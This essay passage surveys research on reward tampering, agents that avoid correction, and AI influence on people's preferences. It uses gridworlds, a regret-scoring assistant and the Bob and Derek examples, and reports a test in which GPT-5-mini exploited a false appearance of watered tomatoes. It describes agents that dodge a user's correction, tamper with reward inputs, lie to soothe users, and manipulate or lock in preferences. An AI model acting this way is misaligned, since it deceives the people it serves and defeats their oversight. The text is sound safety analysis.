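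Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) express the idea as theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug through which it can set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Using the bug is an optimal choice for an agent that scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An agent that scores the future by its current function, and correctly predicts how its altered self would play, leaves the bug alone because using it would lead to worse chess. This result doesn't cover an agent that alters the chess program to report wins, as they note in a footnote.

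*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a small experiment comparing the two objectives. The agent is on a grid where it can push a word that determines which object earns reward. The word initially selects diamonds, but the grid contains more rocks. A standard agent learned to push the word and collect rocks, while a current-reward-function agent left the word alone. The standard agent earned more reward but was much worse at collecting diamonds. The experiment shows that the remedy can work when designers can specify exactly which part of the world is the reward function, which is much harder for a person's attitude to regret than for a word on a grid.

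### How to read an influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues look for these incentives with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximizes, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

To find out whether an agent could gain by controlling something, we look for a path along the diagram's arrows from a decision, through that thing, to a utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that in diagrams with one decision, the incentive is possible exactly when such a path exists. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum to every state, for example, has nothing to gain by changing it.

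Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the diagram contains this path:

posts → opinions → clicks

The system might therefore gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer affect the reward, though the system might still change them as a side effect.

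Two of the paths in the gridworld diagram for a standard agent are:

- action at time 1 → objects at time 2 → reward at time 2
- action at time 1 → parameters at time 2 → reward at time 2

The designers want the agent to earn reward through the objects. Current-reward-function optimization removes the arrow from the later parameters to the reward. Today's parameters still affect every reward in the sum, but they are already set when the agent acts, so the agent cannot change them.

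A longer path may remain, because the later parameters also determine what the agent will do later:

action at time 1 → parameters at time 2 → action at time 2 → objects at time 3 → reward at time 3

### Agents that anticipate a change of objective

A current-reward-function agent can undo its own work. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, pass the user's square, and then spend several more removing the rocks to make room for diamonds. Each action is best according to the reward function in force at the time. This is called time-inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best by the agent's current standard is no longer best by the standard it holds when it is due to carry the plan out.

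Some agents take this into account when they plan. In the gridworld, such an agent predicts that visiting the user would make it stop collecting rocks, which is bad according to its current reward function, so it avoids the user and, for the same reason, leaves the parameters unchanged. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would protect their goals in this way, because a future self with different goals would no longer pursue the present ones.

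Other agents ignore the problem and plan as if the current reward function would govern all their later actions. That assumption removes the longer path from the diagram of what the agent is maximizing. In the gridworld, such an agent doesn't edit the parameters or avoid the user, but it has no reason to seek correction either. If its route happens to cross the user's square, it accepts the correction and starts collecting diamonds. Otherwise, it keeps collecting rocks.

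| Agent | Scores later states by | Plans as if later actions will follow | Behaviour in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The function then in force | The function then in force | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything |
| Considers time-inconsistency | Today's function | The function then in force | Avoids the user and leaves the parameters alone |
| Ignores time-inconsistency | Today's function | Today's function | Leaves the parameters alone and does not avoid the user |

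According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between the last two designs depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Ignoring time-inconsistency has its own dangers. The 2016 paper shows that an agent that doesn't foresee the effects of modifying itself is indifferent to doing so, and might damage itself by accident. A current-reward-function agent also doesn't prepare for a new objective, so it might push the only diamond into a corner just before the user asks for diamonds.

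The results depend on assumptions about the reward function. Everitt and colleagues assume throughout that some reward function is always in force, and they add three more:

- The function is private, meaning that it cannot affect the state of the world directly. It does so only through the agent's actions.
- It is state-based, so the score of a later state depends on that state and not on the function in force at that later time.
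- It is uninformative, meaning that the agent cannot learn how the world works from changes to the function.

Under all three conditions, an agent that considers time-inconsistency may still have an incentive to preserve its reward function, but it has no incentive to change it. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency has no incentive to influence the function at all as long as the first two conditions hold. Privacy fails if other parties can read the function, and an agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that considers time-inconsistency might also change the function to see the user's reaction, if that reaction would reveal something useful.

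### Changing the weight or changing the feeling

Everitt and colleagues do not discuss regret, so applying their results to it is an inference, not one of their findings. It requires a decision about what belongs to the reward function and what belongs to the state. Let y be the woman's payoff, F the points of regret she feels, and w the weight on each point. The score is then:

R = y − w × F

Here w is a parameter of the reward function, like the squares that set the value of rocks and diamonds, while the feeling F is part of the state, like the rocks and diamonds. Under the ex post standard, w is 1 and she feels 10 points of regret if she loses the gamble, so the gamble scores 60 − 5 = 55.

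Suppose the assistant can persuade her that regret should not count, which lowers its score by 2 points. She would still feel 10 points of regret after a loss, but w would fall to 0. A standard agent scores the result by the later weight and gets 60 − 2 = 58, more than the 55 it gets without persuasion, so it has an incentive to persuade her. A current-reward-function agent keeps w at 1 and gets 60 − 5 − 2 = 53, which is less than 55. Freezing the function removes the incentive to persuade her, as it did in the gridworld.

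Now suppose the assistant can spend the same 2 points on arranging reassurance that would reduce her felt regret to zero after a loss. It pays for the arrangement in advance, whether or not she turns out to need it. The gamble then scores 60 − 2 = 58 with the weight still at 1, so the assistant gains 3 points even though nobody has touched the reward function. (If it paid only after a loss, the score would be 59.) The diagram contains this path:

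reassurance → felt regret → reward

Freezing w does not affect this path, because the assistant is changing the state that the function scores. In the gridworld, the designers wanted the agent to have this kind of influence, by moving diamonds. By the same logic, an assistant that removes regret is doing what it was designed to do.

If the woman counts each point of felt regret three times, the gamble scores 45 without reassurance and 58 with it, against 50 for the safe option, so reassurance changes the recommendation. The assistant would gamble on her behalf because it expects to relieve her regret afterwards, even though she has told it how much she wants to avoid regret.

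Under a penalty rule, a lost gamble counts as minus 30 whatever she feels. Reassurance then lowers the gamble's score from 45 to 43, so the assistant no longer has an incentive to arrange it. A forecast of 30 points of regret works the same way if the assistant records it once and never updates it. If the assistant updates the forecast when it arranges the reassurance, the expected regret falls to zero and the score rises to 58.

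An incentive to reassure people isn't necessarily harmful. In the example, 2 points of effort prevent an average of 5 points of real misery, and many people would want an assistant to do that. Under the penalty rule, the assistant would leave her miserable, because her feelings aren't part of its score. But a score based on felt regret doesn't distinguish honest comfort from a lie. If the assistant could remove her regret for 1 point by falsely telling her that the safe option had been withdrawn, it would score 59, so it would prefer the lie. A designer who wants only honest comfort has to add honesty to the objective or forbid the lie separately.

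### When the standard is part of the person

The distinction between w and F is clear if the weight is a number in a settings file. Suppose the file says 3, and the assistant makes one such choice for the woman every week. She is thinking of changing it to 1, which would make the assistant start gambling. By today's setting, each future gamble is worth 45, which is 5 less than the safe option. An assistant that considers time-inconsistency would therefore give up to 5 points a week to keep her away from the settings page, while one that ignores it would give up nothing. The first assistant is acting like the gridworld agent that walks around the user.

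If the weight is instead her own attitude to regret, the assumptions become doubtful, because someone who stops believing that regret matters may also feel less of it. Suppose persuasion reduces the weight to 0 and also cuts her felt regret from 10 to 2. With w frozen at 1, the gamble scores 60 − 1 − 2 = 57, so persuading her is worthwhile after all. Her attitude isn't private in the technical sense, because it directly affects a part of the state that the assistant is scoring.

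If she raises the weight after a bad week, the assistant may also learn something about how losses feel. An assistant that considers time-inconsistency could then gain by prompting her to reconsider her standard, even if it would prefer the standard to stay the same. The state-based assumption also fails if the objective is to make her satisfied by whatever standard she holds later, because the score would then depend on that standard and the assistant could gain by lowering it. These cases limit what the gridworld result can guarantee for regret.

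### Altering the report

An assistant has no direct access to felt regret, so it may rely on evidence such as a survey answer, a complaint or a tone of voice. It could then raise its score by changing that evidence without changing the feeling. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering, or reward-input tampering, in which the agent alters the relationship between the state of the world and the information the reward function receives. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

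They illustrate the problem with another version of the gridworld, in which the agent and the reward function see only four squares near the agent. By visiting a particular square, the agent can add a fake diamond to this view, and the fake moves with the agent like a picture taped to a camera lens. An agent that fills all four squares with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area collects the maximum reward without moving a real diamond. Freezing the reward function doesn't help, because the function is working correctly on false information.

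Language models do something comparable in simple text-based grids. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models on Tomato Watering, a task in which an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. They compared the reward the agent observed with a hidden score for the intended task. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden score, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with exploiting the false appearance, but it doesn't establish that the model planned to deceive. The prompts did not explain the objective, and in another grid a model walked onto a square that could shut it down because it mistook the square for an object to collect.

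In the regret example, suppose the assistant spends 2 points on a survey design that gets the woman to report no regret after a loss, although she feels 10 points of it. If the reward function uses her report, the gamble scores 58, but her actual total is 60 − 5 − 2 = 53. The survey design has therefore raised the assistant's score by 3 points and left her 2 points worse off.

One way to avoid this is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes that an agent learn a model of its environment and compute utility from that model. He compares this to caring about his dogs when they are out of sight. He judges how happy they are from what he believes about them, and watching a film doesn't change that judgment.

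Everitt and colleagues call the resulting scores belief-based rewards. The agent's belief state summarizes what its past actions and observations imply, and the reward function scores that summary. In the gridworld, the agent's history includes the steps that created the fake diamonds, so an accurate belief state still represents the real diamonds as missing. Similarly, an assistant that has designed a misleading survey should still believe that the woman feels 10 points of regret. Its score is then 53, and it has no reason to give up 2 points for the survey.

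The table shows the gamble's score in each case. Every intervention subtracts 2 points, and the woman reports her regret accurately unless the assistant interferes.

| What the assistant does | Later weight, reported regret | Today's weight, reported regret | Today's weight, believed regret | Fixed penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 55 | 55 | 45 |
| Persuades her that regret should not count, without changing the feeling | 58 | 53 | 53 | 43 |
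| Gets her to report no regret | 58 | 58 | 53 | 43 |
| Reassures her so that she feels none | 58 | 58 | 58 | 43 |

Belief-based rewards remove the gain from a false report but not the gain from reassurance, because if reassurance ended her regret, an accurate belief would reflect that. The penalty rule removes both gains, but it depends on other inputs, such as the record of what the safe option paid. If the assistant could falsify that record, it could remove the penalty without changing her feelings or her survey answers.

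Hibbard supports his proposal with examples rather than a general proof. In one, an agent earns utility by matching a hidden variable, which it must infer from two visible ones. The agent could set the visible variables to any values, but it leaves them alone because changing them would make its guesses worse. It has to keep observing them because the environment has a 1% chance of breaking its pattern at each step. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable environment, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need accurate observations.

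Belief-based rewards also require a reward function that can interpret the agent's beliefs. If it misreads them, the agent can gain by entering belief states that look better than they are. The agent's predictive model can also change. Here too, an agent that considers time-inconsistency may have an incentive to preserve its model, while one that ignores time-inconsistency has no incentive to influence it, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model is private.

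Regret also requires the agent's beliefs to represent the feeling at all, which is a harder condition to meet. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the real state only if some possible observation would reveal that state. Their gridworld agent can clear away its fake diamonds and see the real ones again. An assistant whose only evidence is a survey may learn to predict the answers without ever representing the feelings behind them. It would need other evidence, such as whether the woman closes her account or what she tells an independent interviewer.

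### Holding the feeling fixed as well

A designer who wants to remove an assistant's incentive to manage a person's feelings could exclude the assistant's influence on those feelings from the score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for what they call delicate states, which are hard to define a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their examples include political beliefs and preferences. The agent scores its plans as if the delicate state would develop the way it would under some default behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues treat current-reward-function optimization as a special case, in which the delicate state is the reward function and the agent holds it at its present value.

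In the simplest example, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push the person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person, while an agent that scores its plans as if the person will stay put takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, this second agent takes the short path.

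The simplest version, holding the delicate state at its present value, doesn't work for regret. Before the gamble, the woman has no regret about its result, so holding her regret at zero would remove it from the score and make the gamble worth 60. The assistant instead needs to forecast what she would feel if it behaved in some default way. If the default is to say nothing after a loss, the forecast is 10 points. Arranging reassurance then scores 60 − 5 − 2 = 53, so the assistant no longer has an incentive to arrange it.

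The assistant would then no longer comfort her for the sake of its score, even when comfort is easy and honest. It could still affect her feelings by accident. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommendation system in which users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Removing the system's incentive to change users' preferences slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. An assistant that sends market news for unrelated reasons might similarly increase a customer's regret without gaining anything from it.

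The choice of default also affects the score. If the assistant normally sends a kind message that halves her regret, the forecast is 5 points and the gamble scores 57.5 before any cost. The forecast is also hard to test because, as with release and bail, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person.

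## When the chooser and the later self disagree

An assistant that holds today's reward function fixed lets a person's present self decide for her later ones. Suppose the woman with the gamble counts each point of felt regret three times today but will count it only once next year. The gamble scores 45 by her present weight and 55 by her later one, and the safe option scores 50 by both. A better forecast won't resolve the conflict, because the two selves disagree only about how much the regret counts. The assistant has to decide whose weight to use. Economists encountered a version of this problem long before such assistants existed.

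### Plans that people abandon

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who chooses the best plan for spending over time will still follow it later if she is free to reconsider. In his model, a person at date τ values a plan by adding up the satisfaction it brings at each date t, weighted by how far away that date is:

Value at date τ = Σ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t)

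Here C(t) is what she consumes at date t, u is the satisfaction it brings, and λ is the weight. (Strotz treats time as continuous and uses an integral.) Satisfaction may depend on the calendar, since she may enjoy champagne more on her birthday. This causes no inconsistency, because the date of her birthday is fixed. But λ depends on a date's distance from the present, so the weight on a given date changes as time passes.

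Suppose a person gives full weight to rewards in the current week and a weight of 0.6 to rewards in every later week. She can collect a reward of 50 in week 10 or wait for 70 in week 11. In week 1 these are worth 30 and 42 to her, so she plans to wait. In week 10 the 50 has full weight, while the 70 is still worth 42, so she takes the 50, even though she has learned nothing new. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in economics and psychology which finds that people often plan to wait while both rewards are distant, then switch to the earlier one as it approaches.

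Strotz proved that plans of this kind survive reconsideration only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each further period of delay, so that λ(t) = kᵗ. If every week of delay cut the weight by 20%, waiting would be worth 56 to her in week 10, against 50 for not waiting. The ratio would be the same at any earlier date, so she would always wait. If every week cut the weight by 40%, she would always take the 50.

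Economists call people naive if they don't foresee the reversal and sophisticated if they do. Naive planners keep making plans and dropping them. Strotz describes two strategies for sophisticated planners. With precommitment, a person removes the tempting option in advance or attaches a penalty to it. In week 1 the woman would give up as much as 12 points to lock in the 70, because she values it at 42 and otherwise expects to end up with something she values at 30. Strotz's examples include Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest and his choice to draw his salary over twelve months instead of nine. A person who can't precommit can use consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those she will follow.

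The gridworld agents described earlier resemble these planners. An agent that ignores its own future change is a naive planner, while one that considers the change is a sophisticated one, and its detour around the user's square is a kind of precommitment. But an agent can often prevent or cause a change in its reward function, whereas a human planner can't stop her weights from shifting as time passes. Naivety also tends to hurt a human planner, while designers may want it in an agent because it leaves users free to correct the agent. And an assistant's own objective may stay the same while the person it serves changes. Predicting its own changes then won't help the assistant choose between that person's earlier and later wishes.

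Strotz doubted that anyone could choose between the earlier and later selves on principle. Economists usually defer to what the consumer wants, but he argued that doing so is meaningless here because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals." He compared the problem to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the estate for a year and then dies, leaving it to the next. He suggested letting people bind their later selves if the restriction starts a couple of years away, since no immediate pleasure then distorts the decision.

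An AI assistant would make it easy for people to restrict their own later choices. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and help her order fast food. Strotz's reasoning favours the earlier Alice, provided that she changed her mind because the food was near. If she has instead learned that the diagnosis was wrong, her later request is based on better information.

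### A model in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues propose a dynamic-reward model for such cases, which they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- S is the set of states that the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything about her that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
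- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s_t+1, θ_t+1 | s_t, θ_t, a_t) gives the probability of each next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action.
- R(s_t, a_t, s_t+1; θ) is the reward that the person would assign to an action and its result if she were in cognitive state θ.

A person in one cognitive state can evaluate events that happen while she is in another. For example, someone sober can have firm views about what a bartender should serve her when she is drunk, and she can also have views about that while drunk.

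A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. If the woman's weight on felt regret could only be 0.5 or 1, the gamble would score 57.5 or 55, and both selves would choose it. With possible weights of 1 and 3, her selves disagree and the problem is ambiguous. The designer then has to say whose evaluation counts. For a run of H steps, three simple answers are:

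Initial reward: Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_t+1; θ_0)

Real-time reward: Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_t+1; θ_t)

Final reward: Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_t+1; θ_H)

Each sum runs from t = 0 to t = H − 1. The sums differ only in whether they use the cognitive state she starts with, the one she is in at each step, or the one she ends with.

These objectives have rough counterparts in practice. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a recommender system to collect clicks over a long period resembles the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's outlook at that moment. Training a language model on ratings of finished answers resembles the final-reward objective, because the rater has read the whole answer. Recording someone's preferences once and then optimizing for them over a long interaction resembles the initial-reward objective.

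The ex ante standard corresponds to initial reward, since the person evaluates everything that follows at the moment of decision. The ex post standard could correspond to real-time reward, which adds up her evaluations as she lives through each step, or to final reward, which uses her judgment at the end. These two can differ, as they did in the cold-water experiment.

The match is inexact because a feeling can belong to either the world state s or the cognitive state θ. If the designer treats felt regret as a fact in s, and only the woman's weight on it as part of θ, as in the earlier example of reassurance, the initial-reward objective still counts regret that she will actually feel, so it is partly ex post. If regret instead belongs to θ, as a change in how she evaluates the loss, the objective leaves out the later feeling and counts only how she views a loss beforehand, which makes it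 wholly ex ante.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer still has to choose which cognitive state to evaluate outcomes by, even after putting the person's cognitive state θ into the state and writing one reward function for the combination. If the function scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that step, it is the same as the real-time objective. If it doesn't specify which cognitive state to use, the designer still has to choose one.

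### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more, and if it stops, he returns to his original outlook. The original Bob assigns −100 to each step at which the system shows him such material and 10 to each step at which it does nothing. The converted Bob assigns 100 and −100. If Bob starts with his original outlook, the scores over ten steps are:

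| Policy | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy theories | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always show them | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

Under real-time reward, the system loses 100 once, while Bob still objects, and then gains 100 at each of the nine remaining steps. Over two steps, conversion would not be worthwhile, because it scores 0 while leaving Bob unconverted scores 20. Over three steps, conversion scores 100 and leaving him unconverted scores 30. Final reward favours conversion even in a single step, because it does not count Bob's earlier objection.

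Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern for finite problems with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that the person cannot reverse. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, the change scores higher on the real-time objective over a long enough run, because any one-time loss eventually becomes negligible.

One could accept that Bob is better off converted if the numbers are right. This assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs and that adding up the points from each moment measures how well a life goes. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. It also assumes that Bob reports his numbers honestly. The original Bob could block his conversion by changing −100 to −10,000, but the converted Bob could answer with a bigger number, and the exchange would never end.

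Another example from Carroll and colleagues makes the assumption about comparing selves harder to accept. A person's original self assigns 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while her influenced self assigns 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction. Yet over ten steps, inaction earns 50 in real-time reward, while influencing her for nine steps and then stopping earns 185. An AI that maximizes real-time reward therefore acts against both selves' preference to keep her in the state with the larger numbers. Carroll and colleagues think it should respect that preference. Someone who believes the numbers measure happiness could reasonably disagree, because on that view the influenced self is much happier whatever the AI does.

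The numbers and transitions in Bob's case also describe a case in which influence looks harmless. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she assigns −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. Once she has exercised, she assigns 100 to nudges, even for times when she is tired, and −100 to their absence. Many people would object to what the system does to Bob but would want the trainer to nudge Diana, or at least find her case hard. A formula that uses only the numbers and transitions gives the same result for both, so a designer who wants the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone needs further information, such as whether the influence works by misleading the person.

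### Locking in the starting point

The initial-reward objective protects Bob only because he begins with his original outlook. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his preferences, showing him conspiracy theories for ten steps scores 1,000 and leaving him alone scores −1,000. Even if some chance event restored his earlier outlook, the system would score highest by converting him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically asking Bob for his preferences may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

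Lock-in can also give an AI a reason to obstruct people. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a person play a cooking game. The player cares about the score and about delivering finished dishes, but he comes to enjoy any task more by doing it. After putting a single onion in a pot, he will like that job as much as delivering dishes, and he may then play differently. A robot that judges outcomes by his initial preferences would stop him from handling onions, even when handling them would improve the score. An assistant could keep the woman away from her settings page for the same reason.

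An assistant that talks to one person for years could lock in her outlook without anyone noticing, because it would appear to be faithfully doing what she asked. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first records his preferences. A chatbot that optimized for those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

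### The reluctant poet

Scoring by the initial self can also push someone away from that self's outlook. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate living as one.

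Carroll and colleagues assign −10 to each step that Derek spends as an unhappy poet. Suppose each step is a year, the ambitious Derek assigns 10 to a year as a poet, and both the ambitious and the unhappy Derek assign 0 to a year without poetry. He starts writing after the first year and gives up when the encouragement stops.

| Policy over ten years | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
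|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him every year | 90 | −90 | −90 |
| Encourage him for nine years, then stop | 90 | −90 | 90 |

Under initial reward, the assistant talks Derek into a life he hates, and in the process he loses the outlook that made the plan attractive. This standard puts no limit on the harm, since the initial-reward score would still be 90 even if each year as an unhappy poet were worth −1,000 to him.

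The earlier result about agents that ignore their own future change still holds, because the assistant gains nothing from Derek's aversion, which is a side effect of the poetry. Under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, an AI has an incentive to influence someone whenever every optimal policy makes that person's reward function develop differently than it would if the AI did nothing. This definition includes side effects, and the side effect is as bad for Derek as a deliberate change would be.

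An assistant that maximizes final reward encourages Derek for nine years and then stops, so that his ambition has returned by the time he looks back. He then approves of his nine years as a poet, although he was miserable throughout them. Two objectives that both seem ex post can therefore conflict completely, and a designer who wants to count realized regret has to decide when the person should report it.

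### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues compare five other objectives with these three. Four of them are variations on whose evaluation counts or how far ahead the AI looks:

| Objective | How it scores a step | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | By the cognitive states the person would probably have had if the AI did nothing | Gives up on helping her improve on that path, and still turns Derek into a poet |
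| Constrained real-time reward | By her cognitive state at each step, but the AI may not alter how her cognitive state develops | In many cases permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By her current cognitive state, looking only one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and can favour clickbait that later disappoints her |
| Privileged reward | By one cognitive state that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which one is correct, and can still push her away from it |

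The fifth, which they call ParetoUD, doesn't choose between the selves. It requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable, meaning that every self rates it at least as highly as inaction. If EU(π; θ) is the total reward that the person in cognitive state θ expects from policy π, the condition is:

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every θ in Θ

If more than one policy meets this condition, the AI follows one that is Pareto efficient among them, meaning that no other permitted policy is better for one self without being worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each later self would prefer its own career, but every self agrees that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career without comparing how satisfied the cook and the teacher would be, which avoids the problem with adding up Bob's points.

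The rule is very cautious. Suppose the woman gets the safe 50 if the assistant does nothing. A self with weight w on felt regret scores the gamble at 60 − 5w, so the gamble passes only if every self she could become has a weight of 2 or less. If the possible weights are 1 and 3, the self with weight 3 vetoes it. But if she already holds the gamble and the assistant could move her to the safe option, the self with weight 1 vetoes the move. In both cases she keeps what she started with, so the result depends heavily on which option is the default.

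For Bob, Diana and Derek, inaction is the only policy that passes. This protects Bob and Derek, but the trainer never nudges Diana. Every reachable self has a veto, including selves that only manipulation could produce, so one extreme self can block help that all the likelier selves would welcome. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too restrictive and suggest that if no action passes, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious.

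### Philosophers on choosing for changing selves

How much a person owes her later selves may depend on what makes them the same person as her. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, sketches different views of personal identity and suggests that they support different moral claims. On one view, being the same person over time consists of other facts, such as continuity of memory and character, which hold to different degrees. If so, her self thirty years from now might have a claim on her more like another person's, and an assistant would need a stronger justification for sacrificing one self's interests to the other's.

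Parfit later described a "present-aim theory", on which a person acts rationally by following her present aims without giving special weight to her future ones. Carroll and colleagues consider this broadly equivalent to initial reward. They also discuss the philosopher Krister Bykvist's 2006 argument that a person should consider everyone she might become and how each of them would evaluate the world they were in. This is useful advice for Derek, because it makes him consider the future poet's view. It works less well for Bob, because his converted self would be delighted. Carroll and colleagues object that the approach trusts future selves' judgment, which is a mistake if somebody has manipulated them.

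The philosopher L. A. Paul is more pessimistic. According to Carroll and colleagues, she argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people have no rational basis for decisions that change who they are. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised a similar doubt in 2006, because such a decision also changes the values the person would use to judge it. If Paul is right, an assistant that could perfectly forecast the woman's later feelings still couldn't tell her which choice is rational.

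Richard Pettigrew thinks that a rational choice is possible. He wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes that a person in this position treat herself as a collective of selves with different values and choose by a weighted average of their utilities:

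Score of an option = β₁·u₁ + β₂·u₂ + … + βₙ·uₙ

Each u is one self's utility for the option, and the weights β add up to 1. If the woman gives her present self a weight of β and her later self 1 − β, the gamble scores 45β + 55(1 − β), or 55 − 10β. She should gamble if β is below one half and take the safe 50 if it is above. Unlike the veto rule, this rule picks an option however much the selves disagree, unless the scores are exactly tied.

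The choice then depends on the weights. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person who reassesses the weights at each decision may abandon her own plans, which is the problem Strotz described. They also doubt that weights can be separated from values. The original Bob's refusal to see conspiracy theories presumably already reflects how little he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist, so adding a weight could count the same attitude twice. In a 2022 review of the book, Paul found its solution unconvincing.

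A related dispute concerns nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Under one popular test, a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. As Pettigrew explains, Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried in 2019 that this test fails when a nudge changes someone's values, since she may approve afterwards only because it changed them. Bob's conversion would pass this test. Pettigrew's alternative requires the person to approve both before and after the nudge, each time using values that give some weight to her other selves. Carroll and colleagues say their unambiguous-desirability condition generalizes his test to AI policies with many steps.

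Sensible weights may not show that an assistant has respected someone's freedom. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that preference change raises questions about autonomy as well as rational choice, and that philosophers had hardly considered them. If an assistant calculated the woman's weighted average correctly and gambled on her behalf, she could still complain that the weights were hers to choose.

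Some philosophers reject adding up well-being over time. James Griffin criticized this "totting-up" model, and Connie Rosati has discussed the idea that the story people tell of their lives contributes to their well-being in its own right. Nine miserable years might mean something different in Derek's life if they produced a book he is proud of than if they produced nothing. All eight objectives in the dynamic-reward model add up rewards step by step. Carroll and colleagues note that a designer could get around this by including the whole history in the state and giving a single reward at the end, but then someone has to say how good each possible history is.

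### Putting limits on change

Kanwal and Tran extend the dynamic-reward model in a different direction. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and they criticize ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. In their model, the AI maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, subject to limits on how it may change her. Three of the limits bear directly on the cases above:

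- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she may be with the course of events when she judges it by her final preferences.
- Bounded influence limits how far, and how quickly, her preferences may diverge from those she would have had under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences should not be expected to grow.

They also limit conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values, and they want the AI to keep her options open when it is unsure what she prefers.

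Reflective endorsement on its own has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob, once converted, endorses his conversion. The other limits have to rule out that case, and epistemic integrity might do so. Conspiracy theories tend to make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. Because the model represents beliefs separately from preferences, the two cases differ in it, though they were identical in the earlier model. Somebody still has to judge which beliefs are mistaken, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce.

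Derek's case is harder because he may not be mistaken about anything. His assistant could also satisfy reflective endorsement by letting him quit poetry just before the final evaluation. Kanwal and Tran note that requiring endorsement over a period of time instead would make this trick more difficult. They leave the baseline, the tolerances and most of the measurements for later work, and many cases would depend on those choices.

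A limit on dissatisfaction also treats realized regret differently from a scoring rule that subtracts it. If the woman gambles and loses, she will feel 10 points of regret and wish she had taken the safe option. Suppose the designer sets the limit at 8 points for every possible result. The assistant must then refuse the gamble whether the prize is 120 or 12,000, because no prize can offset regret above the limit. A limit of 12 would allow the gamble, and the 10 points of regret she might feel would not count against it.

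## Ways to influence a standard that is fixed in advance

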